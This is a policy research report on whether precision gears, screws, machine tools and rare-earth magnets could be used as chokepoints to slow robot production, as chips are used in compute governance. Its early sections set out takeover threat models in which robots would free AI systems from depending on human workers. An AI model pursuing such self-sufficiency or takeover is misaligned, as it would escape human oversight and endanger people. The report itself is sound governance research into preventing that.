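# Robot supply-chain chokepoints as levers for limiting robot production

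## What robots are made of, and what makes a part controllable

A supply-chain chokepoint is a stage of production with so few producers that the firms downstream must stop if those producers withhold their output. Advanced AI chips have several chokepoints. One company in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines that only one company in the Netherlands sells, and governments have used this to decide who may buy chips. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the chips and data centres it needs. Robots also have a supply chain, which includes precision gears, magnets, motors, sensors and onboard computers. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like the number of capable robots to grow slowly. Whether limits on parts could limit robots, as limits on chips can limit AI, depends on whether any of the chokepoints is also a lever, meaning that someone can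 use it on purpose to change how many robots get built, where, or by whom.

Nobody has settled whether any robot component has a single producer that others would find hard to copy. multipliercg's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a call for research on neglected areas of AI safety, lists this as an open question.

### Why anyone wants fewer robots

AI systems still depend on people to dig quartz, run chip factories and repair power lines. Safety researchers see this dependence as a protection. multipliercg argues that the most dangerous physical actions need several people to go along with them, and that an AI system that harmed the people who maintain it would undermine its own survival. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss the point at which this protection would be gone. Cotra, who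 works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls it self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough for a takeover. Robots would therefore weaken the protection gradually, well before they replaced everyone.

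Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that the last part of the fall could be quick. They describe three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers through phones and wearable cameras, raising physical output perhaps tenfold. This stage needs no new robots, so a limit on robots would not affect it. In the second stage, robots and other machines take over physical work, including making more robots, and their number compounds. In the third, very small machines do the building, and doubling times could shrink to weeks or days.

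They make two estimates of how long the first doubling in the second stage would take. The first compares the physical capital in US manufacturing with the value it produces in a year. The ratio is a little over two, so the capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and they think expert AI management would cut that to a year or less. The second is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and replaces six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works around the clock at the pace of the best workers. It earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. New factories cost more than rented space, and building them quickly costs even more, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Savings on human thinking lower it to about one year.

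The growth would also speed up. Based on other industries' records, they expect robot numbers to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes one year, then the first three take three years in total, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The whole series adds up to six years, so physical limits must intervene by then.

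Forethought presents all this as a rough research note. The capital ratio treats all manufacturing output, including soft drinks, as if the same plants could make robots and factories. An appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years", but the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six. One of the note's caveats applies directly to parts. If some type of machine or factory gets cheaper more slowly than the rest and has no substitute, it holds back everything else. Controlling a part would deliberately create that kind of bottleneck.

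### Bodies or brains

Limits on parts don't matter if software is the main constraint on robots. Cotra leans towards that view. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and expects poor control of robot bodies to be a bigger obstacle than the bodies themselves. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. His doubts are mostly about hardware: hands that cannot feel what they hold, short battery life, and motors that wear out. Even with a working prototype, he thinks it would take ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

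There is good evidence for both. On Cotra's side, LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, describes most uses of humanoids as specialised and often teleoperated, meaning a person steers the robot from a distance. If a robot's body is useful when a person controls it, the problem is its software. Training data seems to be what is missing. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments, while the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded attempts at a task.

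Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* supports Lee's side by comparing human and robot hands. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand from the Chinese maker Unitree has 94 sensors. The Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can carry 4 kg, while an average man can lift 20 kg with each hand. A reader replied that teleoperated robots with much the same hardware could already tidy a messy house years ago. That is a fair point, though tidying a house is much easier than maintaining a chip factory.

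The dispute affects when a limit on parts would matter and which parts it should target. If Cotra is right, a limit would do little now but a great deal later, because good control software can spread to every compatible robot almost at once. The robots that existed at that point would be the first useful workforce, and a limit that began only then would come too late to reduce it. If Lee is right, the parts to watch are in the hands, where designs have not settled and there may be no fixed chokepoint to control. His point about wear also strengthens the case for controlling parts. A robot whose elbow motor fails every few weeks needs a steady supply of spares, so withholding parts would shrink the existing fleet as well as slow new production.

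### Inside a humanoid and an industrial arm

Most of the money in a humanoid goes into its joints. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually a motor, a gear or screw, and sensors in one housing. The motor spins fast but weakly, so a gearbox called a reducer turns that motion into slow, strong rotation. In compact joints this is often a strain-wave gear, or harmonic drive, which works by flexing a thin toothed ring. Some limbs instead use a planetary roller screw, which has threaded rollers that turn rotation into a strong push in a straight line. The motor's torque depends on neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the strongest permanent magnets in mass production. An encoder measures the exact angle of the motor or joint. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 joint actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its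 latest hands. It also splits the cost of a humanoid's parts into five main groups.

| Group | Share of parts cost (McKinsey) | Other large buyers of similar parts |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Electric cars, for motors, magnets and power electronics; far fewer for strain-wave gears and roller screws |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Cars and consumer electronics, for cameras; hardly any for robot-grade force and touch sensors |
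| Computer and control | 10–15% | Cars and consumer electronics |
| Frame | 5–10% | General manufacturing |
| Battery | 5–10% | Electric cars and consumer electronics |

Cooling, wiring and the like make up the rest. These shares are for fairly expensive machines, with parts costing $30,000 to $150,000 per robot. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The typical humanoid on sale is therefore cheaper than the ones McKinsey analyzed, and its parts may account for different shares of the cost.

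An industrial arm, the kind that welds car bodies, has the same basic parts as a humanoid but fewer of them. A common design has six joints. The arm is bolted to the floor and draws power from the building, so it needs no battery or sense of balance. Its controller can sit in a nearby cabinet, and a simple gripper or tool replaces the hand. The parts that could be controlled are therefore mainly the joints and the controller. Arms and humanoids use the same kinds of motors, reducers and encoders, so a limit on those parts would affect both.

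### How many robots there are, and where

Robot arms are still by far the larger business. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 354,000 of them (59%) in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese makers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, and foreign suppliers provided the other 159,000 or so. The federation expects worldwide installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth but far slower than doubling every year.

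The number of humanoids is growing much faster from a small base, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. The federation's first count put 2025 sales at 7,000 worldwide, excluding consumer and military machines (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). *Embodied AI*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts China's production alone at 12,800 that year, about 90% of the world total. IDC counted around 18,000 worldwide (CGTN, 2026).

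Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary at least as much. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at 19,100, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts them at more than 22,000, and IDC puts them at nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) covers an industry report that credits China alone with over 40,000. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. The federation does not require legs, but its figure of 7,000 covers only robots taller than 140 cm, which excludes many of the small, cheap models. A cap on humanoids would first require an agreed definition, and makers would then have a strong incentive to build robots that fall just outside it.

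Sources largely agree that Chinese firms made at least 95% of the humanoids shipped in that half-year. IDC's figures show that Chinese customers bought about 78% of them. Most are not yet doing ordinary work. Koetsier reports that 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and data-collection centres. IDC still expects shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030. To reach that from 18,000 in 2025, output would have to slightly more than double each year for five years, with people still doing much of the building.

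### Four properties of a controllable input

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons chips make a good lever: outsiders can detect them, owners can keep others from using them, regulators can count them, and few firms supply them. The paper rates each input to AI on these four properties. Chips score "high" on all of them, while data, algorithms and skilled people score "high" on none.

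AI chips are easy to detect because developers gather them in enormous numbers. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. A state could still hide a cluster underground, at extra cost, and inspectors cannot tell from outside a building what its chips are running. Robots are harder to detect because a single robot is useful by itself, in any shed with a power supply, so inspectors would do better to watch the factories that make its parts.

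Access to chips can be restricted because they are physical objects, and whoever holds one can keep others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Gears and motors are also physical, so a supplier can refuse to sell them. But most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer at any time, while a gearbox supplier loses that control once it makes the sale.

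A regulator who counts chips can roughly estimate what a whole cluster can do, because each chip has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Robot parts are just as easy to count, but that count is much harder to convert into a number of robots. A thousand joint actuators would be enough for 35 Optimus-like bodies, excluding hands, or 166 arms with six joints each. Neither figure measures how much work the robots could do, which depends heavily on software.

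The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. Sastry and colleagues add that supply is slow to respond, because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This slowness matters as much as the market shares, since a monopoly that a newcomer could break in eighteen months would give its holder a lever for only about that long.

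These high scores all apply to large numbers of chips in data centres. The same paper advises regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, and acknowledges that the chips in phones are too scattered for any one actor to control. Finished robots seem more like phones than data centres in this respect. If the comparison with chips holds anywhere in robotics, it will be for the parts and the machines that make those parts.

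### A fifth test: does anyone else need the part?

Robot parts need one more test, which is how specific they are to robots. A part scores high if robots, rather than cars and other machines, take most of the supply. The chip case doesn't show the need for this test because data-centre AI chips have few other large uses.

Limiting a part that robots share with other products harms other industries too. Withholding motors or magnets would stop car factories long before it caused a noticeable shortage of robots. A government could instead license motors for cars and refuse them for robots, but carmakers that also build robots could evade this rule. MERICS describes Chinese carmakers that have started making robots and reuse car technology in them. GAC puts batteries derived from its electric cars into a robot called GoMate, and XPeng's robot Iron navigates with sensors and software from autonomous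 driving. Such a company could divert car parts to its robots internally, perhaps within one warehouse.

Robot-specific parts have the opposite weakness. They may have few suppliers only because the market is small, so a list of current suppliers doesn't show whether a chokepoint will last as the market grows. McKinsey finds that makers of humanoid components have held back from expanding because demand is still too low to pay for dedicated production lines. If low demand is the only reason a part has few suppliers, rising prices would bring in new ones and end the chokepoint. The chokepoint should last longer for parts that are hard to produce, as McKinsey thinks strain-wave gears are.

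A part can also do well on concentration and badly on specificity, as magnets do. China has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing and refining them, and its export licences have already unsettled supply, but electric cars also use them in large quantities.

### Restraint and denial

Controlling robot parts can mean two different policies. Denial limits a rival's robots but not one's own. Under coordinated restraint, rival states agree to limit robot production, including their own, as with the robot cap in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for managing advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues discuss both kinds of policy for chips. Governments already use export controls to keep chips from competing countries, but limiting chips to slow AI progress as a whole has only been proposed.

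The importance of each of the five tests depends on whether the goal is denial or restraint. Denial needs a part that few firms supply, all of them in friendly countries, and a way to stop resale. Unlike denial, restraint needs the rival's consent and an accurate count of the rival's robots, because no state will hold back for long if it cannot check that the others are doing the same. Detection and counting therefore matter far more for restraint.

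If the worry is an AI system that no longer needs people, it doesn't matter which country the robots belong to. Denying parts to a rival helps only if it lowers the world total of robots, and it may not. If China lost access to Japanese screws or American robot computers, it would have strong reasons to make its own, as would America if it lost access to Chinese magnets. Governments are still likely to prefer denial to a limit that also binds them. Forethought warns that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage if the industrial explosion is fast. A government that believes this will want its rival to slow down and will be reluctant to slow down itself. Safety researchers are also drawn to seeking an advantage over rivals. Alongside takeover, multipliercg's research questions include what would make democracies more competitive in robotics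 against authoritarian countries.

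## Precision gears and screws

If any robot part is a chokepoint like advanced chips, it is probably the precision gear. Nearly every joint of an industrial arm has one, and cars hardly use them. It is out of date, however, to credit a single Japanese group with about 85% of world sales of the most delicate kind, as analysts often do, so that figure is a poor guide to whether restricting gears would limit robot production.

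### Why a joint needs a gearbox

An electric motor's power is its torque, or turning force, multiplied by its speed. A motor small enough to fit inside an elbow might turn 3,000 times a minute with a torque of only 1 newton-metre, about what a 100-gram weight exerts at the end of a metre-long stick. But holding 10 kg half a metre from the elbow takes about 49 newton-metres, and the joint needs to turn only about 30 times a minute. A 100-to-1 reducer cuts the motor's speed to 30 turns a minute and raises its torque to 100 newton-metres, minus friction. A much bigger motor could supply the torque directly, but it would be heavy, and a robot's shoulder has to lift the motors in its elbow and wrist.

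### How a strain-wave gear works

A strain-wave gear has three main parts, one inside another. The outermost is a rigid steel ring with teeth on the inside. A thin-walled steel cup sits within the ring and has teeth around the outside of its flexible rim. The motor turns an oval plug in the middle, which is wrapped in a thin ball bearing. The plug stretches the rim into an oval, so that its teeth mesh with the ring at the two ends of the oval and stay clear of it along the sides. As the plug turns, the two meeting points travel around the ring like a wave. The rim flexes and rotates much more slowly than the plug, and this slow rotation is the gear's output.

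The ratio comes from a small mismatch in the number of teeth. Suppose the flexible rim has 200 teeth and the rigid ring, which stays still, has 202. In one full turn of the plug, each meeting point travels past all 202 teeth of the rigid ring. Each of those must mesh with a tooth on the rim, but the rim has only 200, so the meeting point passes every rim tooth once and two of them a second time. That is possible only if the rim has moved two teeth in the opposite direction. Two teeth out of 200 is a hundredth of a turn, so the motor must turn 100 times to turn the joint once, and the joint turns backwards:

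ratio = flexible teeth ÷ (rigid teeth − flexible teeth) = 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100

Rings with 100 and 102 teeth would give a gear ratio of 50 to 1. The difference in tooth count has to be even because the teeth must line up at both ends of the oval.

Many teeth mesh at once, so the gear has almost no backlash, the free play that makes a joint wobble when it changes direction. HKEX's *業務*, the business chapter of a draft prospectus from the Chinese gear maker Laifual, lists a positioning accuracy of 15 arcseconds, or 1/240 of a degree, for the company's gears. This is an error of about 0.04 mm at the end of a 60 cm arm. Ordinary gears would need several stages to reach the same ratio, and each stage adds weight and play.

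### Cycloidal reducers and roller screws

The joints near the base of an industrial arm carry the whole arm and its load, so they need a sturdier reducer, usually a cycloidal one, which the industry calls an RV reducer. The motor drives a set of ordinary gears, which turn small cranks. The cranks make a disc wobble off centre inside a ring of pins. The disc has a wavy edge with one fewer lobe than there are pins, so each wobble turns it back by one lobe. With 39 lobes and 40 pins, the disc needs 39 wobbles to turn once. If the ordinary gears add a reduction of 3 to 1, the total is around 120 to 1.

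No part of an RV reducer has to flex, and many thick pins share the load. HKEX's *行業概覽*, the industry chapter of an earlier Laifual draft, gives a maximum torque of 28,000 newton-metres for RV reducers and 1,000 for strain-wave gears. Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says industrial robots use RV reducers in the base and large arm sections, and strain-wave gears in the smaller arm sections, wrists and hands. A typical six-joint arm has about three strain-wave gears, according to HKEX.

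Planetary roller screws, which move some humanoid limbs, have several threaded rollers between a threaded shaft and a threaded nut. When the motor turns the shaft, the rollers circle it like planets around a sun, and the nut moves along the shaft. If each turn advances the nut by 5 mm, a torque of 1 newton-metre produces a push of about 1,250 newtons before friction, enough to hold up nearly 130 kg. The more common ball screw uses steel balls instead of rollers. A roller screw can carry much more than a ball screw of the same size because each roller touches the thread along many ridges, while each ball touches it at a point.

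### What is hard to make

The American engineer Clarence Walton Musser invented the strain-wave gear in the 1950s, and the original patents expired long ago, but the gear is still difficult to make because its thin steel cup must withstand repeated bending. Each turn of the motor bends every part of the cup's rim outwards twice. At 2,000 turns a minute, the 10,000-hour life that Laifual advertises means 2.4 billion bends, and a scratch or an impurity in the steel can grow into a crack well before then.

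Heat treatment has to leave the teeth hard enough to resist wear and the wall tough enough to keep bending. It also warps the parts slightly, which makes their final dimensions harder to hold. Laifual does its own heat treatment, gear cutting and bearing production, and keeps critical dimensions within 0.005 mm, less than a tenth of the width of a hair. It considers a product ready for mass production once more than 80% of a batch passes inspection, which suggests that many early units of a new model can fail. *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements carried out*, an interview by Japan's space agency, JAXA, with an executive of the Japanese maker Harmonic Drive Systems, attributes the company's precision to repeated machining and measuring.

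Roller screws are at least as demanding to make. *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*, by the German machine-tool maker EMAG, gives shaft tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre, which require grinding. Cheung counts dozens of machining steps for a high-precision screw and says the work needs skilled people and specialised machines, most of which have come from outside China.

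McKinsey expects strain-wave gears to stay scarce because a new production line needs its own tooling and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve a supplier. Laifual's history suggests that a newcomer can still enter the market within a few years. The company started in 2013, sold its first gears in 2015 and reached mass production in 2017. From January 2023 to December 2025, it nearly tripled its monthly capacity, from 13,400 gears to 39,600. Gear skiving, a faster cutting method, reduced the machining time for core parts from two or three hours to under 15 minutes. The average price of its gears fell from RMB 795 in 2023 to RMB 571 (about $80) in 2025, partly because humanoid makers buy smaller gears.

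Laifual also states in its prospectus that only two Chinese companies, itself included, were mass-producing strain-wave gears for humanoids by the end of 2025. Because Laifual is selling shares, it has an incentive to make the field look hard to enter. Even so, four years from founding to mass production is a much lower barrier than the decades spent developing chip lithography.

### Who makes them

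Harmonic Drive Systems is still the best-known maker of strain-wave gears. *Sinew*, an analysis of trade data and company filings in the robotics and governance newsletter The Body Problem, puts the group's share of the world market at roughly 85% and lists plants in Hotaka in Japan, Limburg in Germany and Beverly in Massachusetts. *Sinew* argues that having plants in three countries makes the group less of a chokepoint than TSMC. This is true for disruptions such as earthquakes and blockades, but less true for policy, because one parent company in Japan holds the patents and most of the engineering. No one has published how production is divided among the three countries.

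China Brief's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* dates the 85% figure to 2023, and for the same year gives 15% of the world market to Leaderdrive, the largest Chinese maker, and 1–5% each to several smaller firms. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot all describe the same market. Cheung puts the Japanese company's share at 80%, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats that estimate, citing Cheung.

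The industry chapter of Laifual's prospectus has more recent numbers, for strain-wave gears sold for robots in China in 2025. The chapter does not name competitors, but its descriptions fit Leaderdrive (Suzhou, founded 2011) and Harmonic Drive Systems (Tokyo, founded 1970). The average prices are revenue divided by units.

| Maker | Gears sold | Share of units | Share of revenue | Average price |
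|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderdrive | 374,000 | 27.5% | 27.6% | RMB 960 |
| Laifual | 291,000 | 21.4% | 12.9% | RMB 570 |
| Harmonic Drive Systems | 60,000 | 4.4% | 8.8% | RMB 1,900 |

The same chapter values the world market for strain-wave gears in robots at RMB 3.3 billion in 2025, including RMB 1.3 billion in China. Even if Harmonic Drive Systems had made every sale outside China, adding its RMB 115 million of sales inside China would bring its world share to only 64%. Its true share must be lower, because other companies also sell in Europe, Japan and America. Laifual paid a consultancy for these numbers and benefits if Chinese firms appear to be winning, but the numbers would have to be very wrong for the 85% figure to be correct.

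Estimates from QYResearch, a market research firm, also suggest that Harmonic Drive Systems has less than 85% of the market. The firm puts 2025 sales of strain-wave gears at about $403 million in Asia-Pacific, $64 million in Europe and $62 million in North America, and the ten largest makers' share of world revenue at about 90%. If Harmonic Drive Systems had 85%, the other nine would share 5%, or around $26 million. But Leaderdrive and Laifual together sold nearly three times that amount to robot makers in China alone.

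The older figure was probably about right some years ago, or right for the most precise gears. China Brief puts Harmonic Drive Systems' share of the Chinese market at 38% in 2022, so its share seems to have fallen sharply within three years, though the 2022 figure may include gears for other machines. Estimates of Leaderdrive's share of the same market range from 26% in 2023 to 30–40%, a J.P. Morgan estimate reported in Humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. Harmonic Drive Systems still has an advantage in quality, or at least in reputation, since its customers in China pay twice as much per gear as Leaderdrive's.

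The market is also small, with worldwide sales of about half a billion dollars a year. McKinsey mentions a Chinese state fund of $138 billion for AI, robotics and other technologies. If money were the only obstacle to making more gears, a government could easily provide it.

There is less evidence on RV reducers and planetary roller screws. The Japanese company Nabtesco, the leading maker of RV reducers, says it has about 60% of the world market for reducers in medium and large robot joints. Several Japanese and European companies, including Rollvis and GSA in Switzerland and Ewellix in Sweden, share the market for planetary roller screws. According to Cheung, Japanese and European makers had about 90% of the Chinese market for these screws in 2022. China Brief reports that four out of five sold in China in 2023 were imports.

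### What China still imports

The most widely quoted figures on Chinese dependence come from a November 2025 paper by staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025) found that China made only 30% of its robot components at home, against a target of 70%. China imported half of its advanced sensors, 70% of its actuators and 90% of its ball screws. The commission doesn't necessarily endorse its staff's research.

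China depends on imports mainly for high-end components. The same paper offers these import shares as examples of advanced components, and it puts Chinese self-sufficiency in mid-tier components at 80–90%. Elsewhere it applies the 90% import share specifically to high-end ball screws. The 70% import share for actuators cannot hold for the strain-wave gears inside them, because Laifual's figures for 2025 show that four Chinese companies supplied at least 71% of the strain-wave gears sold for robots in China, or 55% by revenue.

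Chinese gear makers have kept growing since then. In its reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange, Leaderdrive reported that revenue rose 47% in 2025, to RMB 571 million, and 43% in the first quarter of 2026 (绿的谐波, 2026). Laifual doubled its shipments to 239,500 strain-wave gears in the first half of 2026 (Laifual, 2026). According to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*, the industry has moved from technical breakthroughs to large-scale production. Leaderdrive also reportedly supplies strain-wave gears for Tesla's Optimus robot.

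China relies on foreign suppliers for most of its highest-precision ball screws, according to KGG, a Chinese screw maker. KGG puts the domestic share below 30%, although it also reports that leading Chinese firms can now mass-produce these screws reliably. KGG isn't a neutral source, but it is unlikely to exaggerate its own country's dependence.

If Japan refused to sell strain-wave gears to China today, Chinese robot makers would lose about 4% of their supply by unit count, mostly expensive gears. Losing access to the most precise screws would hurt them more, at least for a while.

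### One step upstream

Chinese gear factories depend on foreign machines, so those machines may be a tighter chokepoint than the gears themselves. According to China Brief, Zhang Yueming, chief scientist at the Beijing gear maker Chietom, told Chinese media that factories in China make more than 80% of RV reducers but import about 90% of their equipment, mostly from Japan. Blaugher and colleagues find a similar dependence in computer-controlled machine tools generally, where Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens control 69% of the Chinese market. Chinese makers held 16% of the high-end market in 2022, twice their share in 2018.

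Other evidence suggests the machines are less scarce. MarketPublishers' *Global High-Precision Grinding Machines for Planetary Roller Screws Market Research Report 2026* lists Studer, Mitsui Seiki and Drake as makers of grinding machines for roller screws, along with Chinese firms such as Qinchuan and Shanghai Machine Tool Works, though the list doesn't show whose machines are good enough. Complete production lines are also available on the open market. EMAG's *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast*, a sales brochure, advertises machines for the flexible and rigid rings of strain-wave gears, for cycloidal parts and for roller screws. Gear skiving may also reduce the need for some machines by replacing slower ways of cutting teeth.

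In September 2025 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The Body Problem, a newsletter, argues that officials were wrongly treating robotics like semiconductors. It estimates that American factories make about $1.1 billion worth of grinding machines a year, while the US imports about $140 million worth, chiefly from Germany, Taiwan and Japan. It argues that tariffs would therefore fall on allies, and that America's real problem is that Chinese suppliers are cheaper, faster and already producing at scale.

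The argument about cost is persuasive, but the grinding data add little to it. According to a footnote, about 99% of the imported machines, by number, are simple sharpening machines, and the average import costs about $608. A machine that can grind gear teeth or screw threads to a few thousandths of a millimetre costs far more. The totals therefore don't show whether America could equip a gear factory without Japanese or German help.

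Bearings are an even weaker candidate for a chokepoint. A strain-wave gear needs a thin bearing that flexes with the plug, and usually a crossed-roller bearing to support the output. China already has a 40% share of precision bearings, compared with 25% for Japan and 20% for Germany, according to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. Laifual makes its own bearings.

Machine tools have one advantage as a lever against rapid robot growth. Withholding them would hardly affect current output, because a factory can keep running the machines it has, but it would slow expansion, because a company that wants to double its output needs about twice as many machines unless it finds a faster process. Laifual, for example, plans to make 800,000 gears a year, enough for 40,000 humanoids with 20 gears each. It intends to install about 28 production lines for flexible rings, 28 for rigid rings, 40 for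 the oval plugs, 10 for bearings and 3 for heat treatment. An inspector who could count those lines could roughly estimate the factory's capacity.

However, the same kinds of machine make parts for cars, aircraft and medical devices, so a general restriction would do enormous harm to those industries. Buyers can also get around restrictions. After many European companies stopped supplying Russia in 2022, China replaced the EU as Russia's main source of machine tools and more than doubled its exports there between 2022 and 2023. Blaugher and colleagues note that some of the Russian imports from China came from subsidiaries of European manufacturers.

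### Joints without precision gears

Robot makers can avoid precision reducers by using quasi-direct-drive joints, which combine a wide, flat motor with a simple planetary gearbox. The wide motor produces more torque than a narrow one of the same weight. In the gearbox, the motor turns a small central gear, which drives several planet gears around the inside of a toothed ring. One stage typically reduces the motor's speed by a factor of 4 to 10. MIT's Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, uses a factor of 6, and many low-cost legged robots have a similar design.

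The low ratio has advantages, especially in legs. A force that moves the joint must also spin the motor, and the gearing multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by the square of the ratio. That is a factor of 10,000 at 100 to 1, but only 36 at 6 to 1. A leg with a low ratio therefore yields when it hits the ground, which protects the gears, and the controller can estimate the force on the foot from the motor's current without a separate sensor.

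A lower gear ratio makes the motor produce more heat when holding a load. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. Holding the 10 kg load from earlier takes about 0.5 newton-metres from the motor at a ratio of 100 to 1 and about 5 at 10 to 1. The same motor would produce 100 times as much heat at the lower ratio, so the joint needs a bigger motor and still drains the battery faster whenever the robot holds something up.

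Planetary reducers are also less precise. According to HKEX, they have a backlash of 5–10 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), compared with less than half an arcminute for strain-wave gears. At the end of a 60 cm arm, that means about 0.9–1.7 mm of play from a single joint instead of less than 0.1 mm, and the play adds up across joints. This is acceptable for a robot that carries boxes, but one that inserts small connectors would need cameras and touch sensors to correct for it.

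The 2025 figures suggest that many humanoid makers have already chosen cheaper joints. Laifual's prospectus assumes about 20 strain-wave gears per humanoid. But it also estimates that China shipped about 15,200 humanoids and that humanoids took about 150,000 strain-wave gears, or 11% of those sold for robots in China. That is about ten gears per humanoid, half the assumed number. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* puts world production of roller screws for humanoids at about 15,700 in 2025, roughly one for each humanoid built that year. A design that uses roller screws needs several, so most humanoids must have none.

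Buyers can also get the simpler parts from many more suppliers. TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* describes the market for planetary reducers as relatively fragmented, unlike the market for strain-wave gears. McKinsey considers cycloidal drives easier to scale up than strain-wave gears. According to KrASIA, the Chinese company Direct Drive Tech has shipped more than five million joint modules that have no reducer, although these go into consumer robots, not humanoids.

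So a shortage of strain-wave gears would probably make humanoids clumsier and weaker before it greatly reduced their number. Industrial arms would be harder to adapt, because an arm that welds or assembles parts has to return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre all day, and a compact wrist has no space for an RV reducer. Restricting strain-wave gears would therefore limit industrial arms, which factories already have in the millions, more than the general-purpose robots that worry safety researchers.

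### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Strain-wave gears | RV reducers | Planetary roller screws | Precision grinding machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect production? | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can suppliers exclude buyers? | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Can regulators count them usefully? | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few firms supply them? | Medium, falling | Medium | High for now | Medium |
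| Do robots take most of the supply? | High | High | Medium | Low |

These scores are judgments, and the evidence is best for strain-wave gears. Laifual's new plant, at about 47,000 square metres, is easy to see but looks like any other machine shop from outside. So few roller screws are made today that a small workshop could make a noticeable share of the world's supply without attracting attention. Suppliers can refuse to sell any of these parts, but strain-wave gears can be as small as 13 mm across and would be easy to smuggle.

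Gears are easy to count inside a factory but not elsewhere. CSET warns that nobody has reliable data on robot supply chains, because most sales are private deals between companies and robot makers don't publish their parts lists. A regulator would also need to know each robot's design, since a humanoid may contain 20 strain-wave gears or none. Spare-part orders could reveal a good deal about fleets that use these gears, because a robot working around the clock reaches 10,000 hours in 14 months and may need new gears soon after.

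Strain-wave gears, unlike magnets, probably go mostly into robots. The consultancy estimates sales to robot makers at about $460 million, close to QYResearch's estimate of $530 million for all uses. Limiting these gears would therefore disrupt other industries less than limiting the other parts considered here, and would have little effect on the car industry.

Whether the supply of strain-wave gears is concentrated enough to limit robot production depends on which countries take part. Japan, a possible partner in any controls, could no longer deny China these gears, because China makes most of its own. But if China and Japan restrained production together, inspectors could cover most of the world's strain-wave gear production by visiting about ten companies, though they would have to watch for new ones and for robots that use simpler gears.

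## Rare-earth magnets

China makes about 94% of the strongest kind of magnet, a larger share than TSMC had of the most advanced chips, but humanoids used only about 0.03% of the world's supply in 2025. Strain-wave gears, by contrast, go mostly into robots, but several countries can make them.

### Why joint motors use them

A motor turns because a magnetic field pushes on wires that carry current. Its torque grows with the strength of the field, the current and the size of the motor. More current produces much more heat, and a bigger motor adds weight, so a small joint needs strong magnets. *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025), by the magnet-industry research firm Adamas Intelligence, reports Elon Musk's explanation that Tesla's Optimus uses permanent magnets in its arms because space there is limited and the motors must be as small as possible.

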